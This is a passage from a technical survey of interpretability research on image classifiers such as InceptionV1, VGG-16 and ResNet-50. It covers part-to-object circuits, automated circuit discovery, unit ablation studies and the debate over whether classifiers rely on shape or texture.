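| Car with its wheels behind a hedge | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Shop window above a parked bicycle | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The unit does not fire on the inverted car, which has all the same parts as the upright one, because they are in the wrong places. The negative weights keep the unit from firing on the office building. If they were zero, the building's top row of windows alone would give 7 − 5 = 2, and the unit would fire.

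The toy unit also makes mistakes. It responds more to the shop window and bicycle than to the real car behind the hedge, because a weighted sum does not depend on whether the wheels and windows belong to the same object. The real unit has hundreds of other inputs that could help, such as evidence for the car body.

*Visualizing Weights* checks the arrangement using all the input units, not just a few selected ones. At each position in the car unit's window, the weights on those units define a direction, and the researchers made a feature visualisation of it. The resulting grid of pictures shows features resembling car windows above features resembling wheels. This method would be less useful at a position that supports the unit for several unrelated reasons, because one picture can't show them all separately.

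All of this evidence comes from the weights. Neither article reports testing the car unit on inverted cars, or on cars with the windows and wheels swapped, which would be an easy way to check whether the arrangement matters as much as the weights suggest.

### Separate pathways for left- and right-facing dogs

A car looks much the same photographed from the left or the right, with windows above wheels either way. Dog heads are harder to detect in both orientations because the snout changes sides. A filter that detects a snout to the left of an eye responds weakly or not at all when the picture is mirrored, and max-pooling compensates only for small shifts.

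Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that detects dog heads facing either left or right, over four layers from mixed3b to mixed4c. One set of units detects heads facing left, and a mirrored set detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Later units take positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

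The toy example below, which also uses invented numbers, shows why the inhibition is useful. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position and r the evidence for a right-facing one. The two pathways compute max(0, l − r) and max(0, r − l), and a unit that adds them outputs |l − r|.

| Picture | l | r | Output with inhibition, \|l − r\| | Output of a simple sum, l + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
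| Dog facing left | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog facing right | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Eyes, fur and a snout in no particular arrangement | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Both methods tolerate a change in the direction the head faces. The simple sum does so by ignoring where the parts are, so it can't distinguish a head from a jumble of its parts. With separate pathways, each pathway can require a particular arrangement, and only the last unit, which combines them, tolerates the change. Olah and colleagues point out that the simple sum would have been easier to learn, and they were somewhat surprised that training produced separate pathways instead.

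A dog facing the camera might also produce 3 and 3, and the toy circuit would miss it. The real network can still detect the dog because its head units get more direct input from eyes, snouts and fur that bypasses the two pathways. This makes the circuit more useful but harder to analyze, since we don't know how much of a head unit's response depends on each route.

The position of the weights supports this account. In the circuit's units for a head together with a neck, the grids have positive weights for a head only on the correct side, which is to the right of the neck if the animal faces right. The grids of the units that combine both directions are also arranged more precisely than they need to be. The region where a left-facing head supports the unit extends from the centre in one direction, and the region for a right-facing head extends in the other, so the snouts end up in the same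 place. The unit's output therefore indicates roughly where the snout is, whichever way the dog is facing.

The unit mixed4b:409, part of this circuit, shows why naming units can be difficult. Photographs of dog heads activate it strongly, but they would also activate a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector of some kind of fur that grows only on heads. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah argues against both alternatives because the unit's feature visualisation contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head. This is reasonable evidence, though such images can mislead, as with the fur unit mixed4a:143.

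The slides also report that when the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. The account predicts this result, and removing a unit that merely correlated with right-facing animals would not have caused it. But the slides give no figures, so we can't tell how many animals the network misclassified or whether it also did worse on animals facing left. Olah and colleagues planned an article on this circuit, including tests that would edit the weights, but Distill's list of articles in the series does not include one.

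### One car feature, many dog units

Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car feature from mixed4c over several units in mixed4d that seem to respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Their diagram shows three of these units, mixed4d:241, mixed4d:277 and mixed4d:417. We might have expected the car unit to support a better car unit in mixed4d, and so on up to the class scores for sports cars and minivans.

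Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition. They consider the polysemantic units in some sense deliberate because the network already had a fairly pure car unit in mixed4c and then mixed that unit's output with dog features. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, the mixed units might only show that it had failed to do so.

This makes the progression from parts to objects to class names less straightforward. Up to mixed4c, the car can be traced through units with sensible names, but in the next layer part of the path goes through units that most people would label "dog". Removing such a unit could lower the scores of some cars as well as some dogs. Its weights to mixed4e are also hard to interpret, like those of any polysemantic unit. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the same obstacle in language models, where such a unit's contribution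 depends on the context.

Olah and colleagues show that the car unit has sizeable weights to these dog units, but they don't trace how later layers recover the car feature. Some of the weights might therefore be a side effect that does little harm to the rest of the network, rather than a way of storing cars. The dog units also aren't the only units in mixed4d that carry information about cars. Rajaram and colleagues searched mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d for units involved in recognising cars, and report finding car detectors in all three layers. They judged this from the images that activated each unit most strongly, which can hide a unit's other responses, but mixed4d most likely has some units mainly for cars as well as some dog units that carry part of the car feature.

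### Where do the boundary units lead?

Neither the car circuit nor the dog-head circuit is documented as using boundary detectors such as mixed3b:345. The car circuit starts in mixed4b, and Olah and colleagues don't trace its window, wheel and body units back to mixed3b. The dog-head circuit does start in mixed3b, but they describe its units in that layer as the beginnings of the two head pathways.

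The best evidence about how later layers use outlines concerns the curve detectors in the same layer. According to Olah and colleagues, these detectors support units for complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry in the next layer. Boundary units could plausibly contribute to the same shapes, because a curve along a boundary is more informative about an object than a curve in a carpet pattern. This is an inference from what would be useful, and confirming it would require checking the weights from mixed3b:345 to mixed4a.

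Imprecise position might limit how useful these units are. Pooling between mixed3b and mixed4a doubles the spacing of neighbouring positions to 16 pixels, so mixed4a receives only a boundary's rough location. This is accurate enough to detect that fur ends on the left, but not to trace the outline of an ear.

A fairly easy way to begin filling this gap would be to rank the units of mixed4a by the size of their weights from the boundary units, as the Circuits researchers did one layer earlier for the high-low frequency detectors. Tracing the connections further with expanded weights would be riskier because that method ignores the ReLUs. If a later unit responds to an object's outline whichever side the object is on, its inputs could cancel in the calculation, as they do for unit 345.

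### Finding circuits by activity and gradient

The circuits above took a lot of expert work to find, and several groups have tried to automate the search. According to *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), Hamblin and colleagues used structured pruning in 2022, which removes whole units or filters that the chosen behaviour doesn't need.

Rajaram and colleagues start from a few pictures of a concept. For each unit m in one layer and n in the next, they calculate

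A(m, n) = average over pictures of |yₘ| · ∂‖yₙ‖/∂yₘ,

where yₘ and yₙ are the units' activations and ‖yₙ‖ is the L2 norm of the later unit's map. The score is high if m is active in the pictures and a small increase in m would also increase n. A large weight from a unit that never fires on cars therefore counts for nothing in a car circuit.

The method then keeps k units per layer. It starts with a guess and goes back and forth through the layers, each time choosing the units with the highest total score across their links to the units selected in the neighbouring layers. It stops when the selection no longer changes.

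With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, the method found the car unit mixed4c:447 and all three of its known inputs. Five random units from mixed4b would include those three about once in 2.2 million tries. The agreement is weaker evidence than this number suggests, because any method that prefers units active on cars has a good chance of finding them. In a further test on pictures of sports cars, the researchers replaced the activations along the circuit's connections with those from a picture of a banana. This changed the network's output more than doing the same for random units, units chosen by weight size, or units chosen by their effect on the car classes.

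### Removing one ingredient of a class

For a more controlled test, Rajaram and colleagues built CatFish, a data set with known components in each class. Each picture shows two small photographs from different ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, on a plain background, and is labelled with that pair of classes. They made 20 paired classes from 10 ImageNet classes, with 3,000 training pictures per pair, and fine-tuned InceptionV1 on them.

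They then looked for a circuit for each individual ingredient, using 25 pictures per ingredient that showed, for example, two tabby cats. To test a circuit, they cut only the connections between its units in the first two layers they studied. If the circuit represents "tabby", accuracy should fall for all the classes that contain a tabby and stay the same for the others.

Cutting the circuits found by the new method lowered accuracy on the relevant classes much more than cutting the most active units did. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, because the network stopped misclassifying their images as the affected classes. When the researchers cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network pictures of a sports car with a loafer, it spread its predictions about equally over all the classes that contain loafers. The network could still recognize the loafer but not the car, which is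 much better evidence for a specific circuit than a general drop in accuracy.

Cutting units chosen by the size of their weights had a negligible effect, about the same as cutting random units. This raises a concern about reading circuits by hand, because researchers who do so usually pick connections by weight size too. However, the paper describes the comparison only briefly and doesn't say whether the selection started from a unit already known to detect the concept, as Olah and colleagues' work on cars did. If it didn't, the comparison is unfair to their method. Even so, the result is a good reason to check whether a unit with large weights is actually active on the pictures being studied.

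CatFish also differs from the problem of parts and objects because each of its classes consists of two whole objects side by side, and their arrangement doesn't matter. A network could solve it by detecting each object separately and combining the results, whereas a car unit has to detect that the wheels are under the windows. The network was also trained on classes with this structure, so the researchers were likely to find it. Ordinary ImageNet classes may not divide as clearly.

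The same method worked on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. People can fool CLIP by putting a misleading word in a picture. Rajaram and colleagues collected photographs of red and green traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written over them, and CLIP chose the right colour for only 3 per cent. After they removed a circuit for text, which accounted for 6 per cent of the connections in one layer, it was right 87 per cent of the time. The result shows that circuits found this way can have large and useful effects, although finding text is a different task from assembling objects.

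Each circuit has the same number of units in every layer, which Rajaram and colleagues call the method's main limitation. A concept that needs one unit in mixed4c and thirty in mixed4d would not fit this constraint.

### Circuits made of directions

If parts are spread over several units, a circuit of single units may miss them. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, therefore connect directions instead. For each class, they take 50 pictures and proceed in three steps:

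1. Divide each picture into regions with similar activations, starting from the last layer. Each region is then divided again using the activations of the layer before, so regions in early layers lie inside those from later ones.
2. Run the cut-out regions through the network and group those with similar average activations. The centre of each group is a concept.
3. Measure how strongly each concept contributes to each concept in a later layer.

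The last step is to train a linear classifier to separate an earlier concept's regions from random pictures, which gives a direction for that concept. The strength of its connection to a later concept is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small step in that direction brings the network closer to the later concept's centre. Chance would produce a share of 0.5.

In VGG-16, one of the tow truck concepts in the ninth convolutional layer, "wheel on the road", combines wheels and asphalt from the eighth. For churches, a concept for a roof against the sky combines separate concepts for roofs and sky. These examples are quite close to the simple account in which parts combine into objects, except that the network combines parts with their surroundings as readily as with other parts. Similarly, in InceptionV1, the bird concepts for the class "jay" in the last layer, mixed5b, draw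 on bird parts, tree branches and background in mixed4c. In both networks, the background also contributes strongly to the final classification.

The roof against the sky is also this work's closest example of a boundary contributing to an object detector. But the method doesn't test whether the roof's outline matters, or only that roof and sky are next to each other.

Kowal and colleagues built such graphs for every layer of VGG-16, MobileNetV3 and the vision transformer MViT, and averaged over ten classes. The number of concepts peaked at about 20, at 30 to 40 per cent of the network's depth, and fell to about two in the last layer, typically one for the object and one for the background. The branching factor, which measures how many concepts combine into one, ranged from 5 to 15 before also falling to about two. If a typical concept in the middle layers has 5 to 15 inputs, a diagram with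 three inputs to a car unit is probably a considerable simplification.

The peak of 20 depends on the method, however. The grouping step starts with 25 groups per layer and discards the weaker ones, so it can't find more than 25 concepts in any layer. Because the regions are nested, early concepts are always pieces of later ones in the pictures, so only the connection strengths provide evidence that the network builds later concepts from earlier ones.

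To check that the concepts matter, the researchers subtracted a random concept's direction from the activations in each of four layers, for 50 ImageNet classes. In every network they tested, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. Concepts more strongly connected to a class also tended to produce higher scores for it when the network received only their cut-out regions. These results support the concepts and connections overall, but not any particular connection, such as the one from wheels to "wheel on the road".

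The graphs can also help explain mistakes. ResNet-50 misclassified one picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The tricycle's wheels and handlebars matched the concepts for tricycles, but the folding hood and the background matched those for rickshaws. The network had apparently detected the right parts but given too much importance to a misleading one.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) criticises these graphs for not following the network's own structure, which makes it hard to find where a concept first appears. This is a drawback of using directions, because a group centre is a product of the clustering, whereas a unit such as mixed4b:373 has an exact location in the network.

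Rajaram and colleagues select units, which shows where information is but not which connections carry it. The more recent *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of connections instead. It studies vision transformers, where image patches exchange information without convolution. The method takes pairs of pictures, one of them altered to remove the evidence for the object, and swaps activations between them to see which connections affect the decision. The aim is to find a set of connections that is sufficient for the network's behaviour on a class. Cutting a circuit and measuring the fall in accuracy tests whether the circuit is necessary, not whether it is sufficient, and most of the evidence from InceptionV1 concerns necessity at best.

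### Are the known circuits typical?

The car and dog-head circuits may be unusually clear cases, since researchers searched a large network and chose to publish examples they could explain. In his slides, Olah says that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 units up to mixed3b, it contains about 850 of the 3,000. The team would then understand about 2,150 of the other 9,000 units, or about a quarter, in the later layers, where the network assembles objects.

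Olah replies that others can check whether claims about circuits are wrong, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. Researchers have tested this by removing the detector for right-facing heads and by writing curve detectors by hand, which took hundreds of units over five layers. This is a good reply for the circuits tested in this way, but it doesn't establish how many others would pass, since the tested circuits may be real but exceptional.

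Automatic methods help more with this objection because they select units by the same rule for every class. Kowal and colleagues found meaningful directions for 50 randomly chosen classes, which is hard to attribute to careful selection of examples. But people still picked the clear compositions in the paper, such as the wheel on the road, from much larger graphs.

We don't know whether other networks build the same objects in the same way. Olah and colleagues call their evidence across networks anecdotal, and it covers only simple features such as curve and high-low frequency detectors. To show that the car circuit is general, someone would have to find window, wheel and car units in AlexNet or VGG-16 and check that the weights between them also favor windows above wheels.

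## Does the classifier rely on these units?

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a unit is to ablate it, usually by setting its activation map to zero, and measure how much accuracy drops. The drop can be small even if the unit is useful, and a large drop doesn't always show that the network needed what the unit detects.

### How an ablation can mislead

Removing a unit may reduce accuracy only slightly because other units carry the same information. Suppose a later unit fires when the evidence for a head is above 3, and two head units contribute 4 each. Removing either one leaves 4, so the later unit still fires and both head units look unimportant. Removing both leaves 0, and the later unit stops firing. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) points out that a network trained with dropout can copy information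 into several directions, which protects it against missing units. Such a network would withstand ablation until researchers had removed all the copies.

Accuracy may drop sharply when researchers silence boundary units because the later layers then receive inputs unlike any they saw in training. Along a cat's outline, for example, boundary units normally fire together with units for edges, curves and colour contrast. If researchers silence only the boundary units, the next layer receives the edges and curves without the usual boundary signal, and this unusual combination may cause the wrong answer.

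The value that replaces the unit's output also matters. If a unit outputs 10 in a tenth of all pictures and 0 in the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Morcos and colleagues found that in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replacing activation maps with their averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros. Zero is probably milder because many ReLU units output 0 most of the time, but it is still unnatural in pictures where the unit would have been active.

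### Removing the units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues took their VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene, and removed the 512 units of conv5_3 one at a time, without retraining the network. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new pictures. They measured balanced accuracy at telling one kind of scene from all the others, for which guessing gives 50 per cent.

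The four most important units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network labels an image "ski resort" only when that class has the highest score, it will rarely give that label to other images. The first three figures would then mean that it recognised about 63, 28 and 7 per cent of the ski resorts.

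The other scenes show the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The ranking and the test used different pictures, so luck in the ranking can't explain the difference.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because the balanced test checks only whether the network mistakes other kinds of scene for ski resorts. With 492 units removed, the network mostly avoids that mistake, but it hardly recognises any of those scenes.

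These results also concern the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, where the four units respond to whole objects and to snow. Trees and houses are parts of a ski resort roughly as heads and legs are parts of a dog, so the experiment makes reliance on part units more plausible, although it doesn't test part units in an object classifier.

### Which units matter for cats and bicycles?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues came closer to testing part units. They calculated δ, the average drop in a class's score when a unit is switched off, for all 256 conv5 units of the AlexNet they had fine-tuned for object detection. They called a unit discriminative for a class if its δ was more than two standard deviations of δ over all 256 units. On average, nine units per class qualified.

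The number nine depends heavily on the threshold. If every δ were random noise around zero, about six of the 256 units would still pass it. Removing whole groups of units gives more convincing evidence. The average class score was 69.2 with all units in place. Removing a class's discriminative units lowered it by 48.6, while removing all the others, about 247 units, lowered it by only 28.8. The 16 classes had 105 discriminative units between them, so there was little sharing.

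Combining these results with the annotators' descriptions shows what the discriminative units respond to.

| The unit responds to | All units | Discriminative units |
|---|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing identifiable | 78% | 18% |

Forty per cent of nine is about four units per class. But an average of 18 units respond to a class's parts, so about 14 of them have no clear effect on the class's score when removed alone. Some may be redundant, and others may have little weight in the later layers. Finding a unit that responds to cat ears is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on that unit to recognise cats.

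The important units also differ between classes. For cats, most of them respond to parts of the head, while for horses they respond more to the body and legs. Some of the important units for bicycles and birds respond to the nameless patches mentioned earlier, such as the bottom of a wheel, or a wing together with a tail.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports a related result for connections instead of units. For each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers removed the connections that contributed least to the class's output. A median of 5 per cent of the connections was enough to preserve 85 per cent of the original function, by their own measure.

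### Are selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these findings. They measured how selective each unit is for a class with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 if the unit is active for only one class and 0 if it is equally active for all. They then removed units and recorded how much the network's overall performance suffered.

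In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, more selective units tended to be less important. The correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43 and came mostly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or the images that activate them most, might be misleading.

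This warning applies less clearly to part detectors, because the index measures selectivity for classes rather than parts. Suppose a unit detects animal heads perfectly, with an average activation of 2 for each of 400 animal classes and 0 for each of the other 600 classes. Its index is only about 0.43, while a unit that responds only to a logo found in one class gets 1. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features and that their results may not apply to it.

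Removing a unit can sharply lower accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. If a network with 1,000 classes starts to misclassify half the pictures in one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, where they removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the change in accuracy for every class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a conv5 unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

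Zhou and colleagues found that removing any one of more than half of the conv5 units in this network lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing units that were more selective for a class tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class. They also confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the loss in overall accuracy, so the two sets of results are compatible. The per-class measure is better for explaining how a network recognises a particular object.

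However, the worst drop in class accuracy can exaggerate a unit's importance, because the largest of 365 or 1,000 drops will be above zero by chance. The problem is worse on ImageNet, where each class had only 50 test pictures, so one picture changes a class's accuracy by 2 points. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, removed one of the rotated directions, and reversed the rotation. Chance would inflate the worst drop for rotated directions just as much, but the drops for real units were larger. This also adds to the evidence that units are more than arbitrary directions.

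How much a network relies on single units depends partly on its training. Batch normalisation and dropout in conv5 both reduced the damage to the worst-affected classes. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in all their convolutional networks unless they said otherwise, which may explain some of the difference between the studies. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that within a single network, some units matter for most classes, others only for specific classes, and some not at all.

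### Has anyone removed boundary or part units?

The clearest ablation of a part unit comes from Zhou and colleagues, who removed a unit that responds to wheels from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and wheels are an important part of the three classes that lost the most accuracy. We would expect this if the network uses the unit as a wheel detector, but it is one selected example, and the description "wheels" is based only on the images that activate the unit most strongly.

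In InceptionV1, the closest case is the unit for a right-facing head and neck. Olah's slides describe its removal but give no figures. There appears to be no published ablation of boundary units such as mixed3b:345. Zhou and colleagues removed every unit in three convolutional layers of their scene network, which may have included some boundary units, but they sorted the results by the size of the drop, not by what the units respond to.

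Removing unit 345 alone would be a weak test, because it covers only vertical boundaries and nearby edge and curve units could partly replace it. A better experiment would remove the whole family of boundary units in mixed3b, compare the damage with the damage from removing equally active units of other kinds, and report the results for each class separately. Replacing the boundary units' outputs with their outputs on another image, instead of removing the units, would keep each unit's values within its normal range.

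### Blacking out parts of the picture

Researchers can also leave the network intact and remove the part from the picture. For each of the 105 parts outlined in PASCAL-Part, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out the part's pixels and measured the average drop in the classifier's score for the object.

The wheel was the only part that mattered much for classifying bicycles. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. The torso was important for horses and cows, but less so for cats and dogs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the network relies on parts that are often visible and look similar from one object to the next. Bus wheels are often hidden in these photographs, for example, and many pictures of pets are close-ups of the head.

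Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that blacking out a part leaves its outline visible. When a cat's head is blacked out, the outline of its pointed ears remains, so the experiment may underestimate how much the network relies on heads. The experiment provides almost no evidence about boundary units, because a black patch can strengthen the boundary between the head and the background.

Part size is another problem, because the loss in score correlated at 0.87 with the part's share of the object, as we would expect if covering more of an object makes it harder to recognise. The loss also correlated at 0.65 with how well the best combination of conv5 units detects the part, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take as evidence that networks learn detectors for the parts that help recognition. But large parts also have higher detection scores, as noted earlier, and when we hold size constant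 using the standard partial correlation formula, the second correlation falls to about 0.1. The claim may still be right for wheels and heads, which have good detectors despite their size, but it is doubtful as a general rule.

### Do classifiers recognise textures instead?

Parts could matter much less than these experiments suggest if classifiers mainly recognise textures. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued that they do in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They were disputing what they call the shape hypothesis, the view that networks combine edges into wheels and windows and then into cars. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

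The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

If the networks also favor texture when they classify ordinary photographs, fur units like mixed4a:143 should matter more than snout or leg units, and boundary units should matter little. But some of the "textures" were pictures of many identical objects, such as bottles standing side by side. A unit for bottle necks would also respond to these pictures, so a network that chooses the texture is not always ignoring parts.

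The preference also depends on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent after ordinary training.

### Parts without an arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify pictures without using information about where features are. Their BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that calculate class scores separately for each small patch of the picture and then average them. With 17×17-pixel patches, the correct class had one of the five highest scores for 80.5 per cent of pictures, about as often as with AlexNet. With 33×33-pixel patches, the figure was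 87.6 per cent.

The patches with the most evidence often showed parts or boundaries, such as eyes and legs for animals, beaks for flamingos, and the place where the suit meets the neck for bridegrooms. Some patches showed things that accompany the object. For example, the network recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the angler holding it.

BagNets can therefore use small parts, but they can't check whether the windows are above the wheels. Five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a complete bicycle with two. BagNets show that a network can reach decent accuracy on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, but ordinary networks may still use it.

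Brendel and Bethge therefore also tested ordinary networks. They scrambled pictures with an algorithm that preserves textures and small features but not their positions, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. They also covered patches of a picture, both separately and all together. If a network combines distant parts, the effect of covering all the patches should differ from the sum of the separate effects. In VGG-16, the two differed little for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed stronger interactions between patches. This suggests that, at least for VGG-16, small parts matter more than the layout of the whole object. The comparison did not include InceptionV1, so it provides little evidence about the car unit mixed4c:447.

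### Removing shape and texture separately

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the result from the images with conflicting shapes and textures. They argue that the repainted textures still contain colours and pieces of outline, and that the texture fills the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose shapes.

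They instead weakened one kind of information at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail while mostly keeping edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| | Shuffled, 3×3 grid | Shuffled, 6×6 grid | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
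| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the shuffled squares are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The regions that conv3 to conv5 units in AlexNet actually use are 50 to 70 pixels wide on average. An eye, a wheel or a small head can therefore stay whole in the coarse shuffle, but the fine one will often cut through it. We would expect this pattern from a network that relies on parts more than on their arrangement.

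Shuffling also creates false boundaries wherever two squares meet, and the finer grid has many more of them. Boundary units probably fire along these boundaries, so some of the drop may come from misleading signals instead of missing parts. Burgert and colleagues mention these block-like artefacts as a limitation.

The comparison between shape and texture is also uneven. By the researchers' own measures, the fine shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape information, but smoothing with almost the same settings left 52 per cent of the texture. Stronger smoothing might have lowered accuracy much more. When further tests removed two kinds of information at once, networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only colour. These results support Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, although they rely on the same imperfect methods.

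Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the conflicting images are unreliable, partly because many of them are hard to recognise. They also object to reporting only a ratio, because a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. They think Burgert and colleagues' approach doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

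The REFINED-BIAS test uses separate images for shape and texture, drawn from classes that people and networks can recognise by the cue being tested. Ten classes, such as hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberries, test texture. For each image, the network gets 1/r points, where r is the rank of the correct class among all its answers. If S is the average for shapes and T the average for textures, the preference for texture is T / (S + T). An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on images whose shape and texture conflict.

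The balanced score depends on which classes the researchers chose. If they had picked harder shapes, S would fall and the same network would seem biased towards texture. More usefully, among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be better at recognising both shapes and textures. Kim and colleagues count distinctive local structures as shape, so this result is compatible with part and boundary units contributing alongside texture units. It doesn't show which units carry the information, or whether single units or combinations do. Repeating the test after removing known part units would help to find out.
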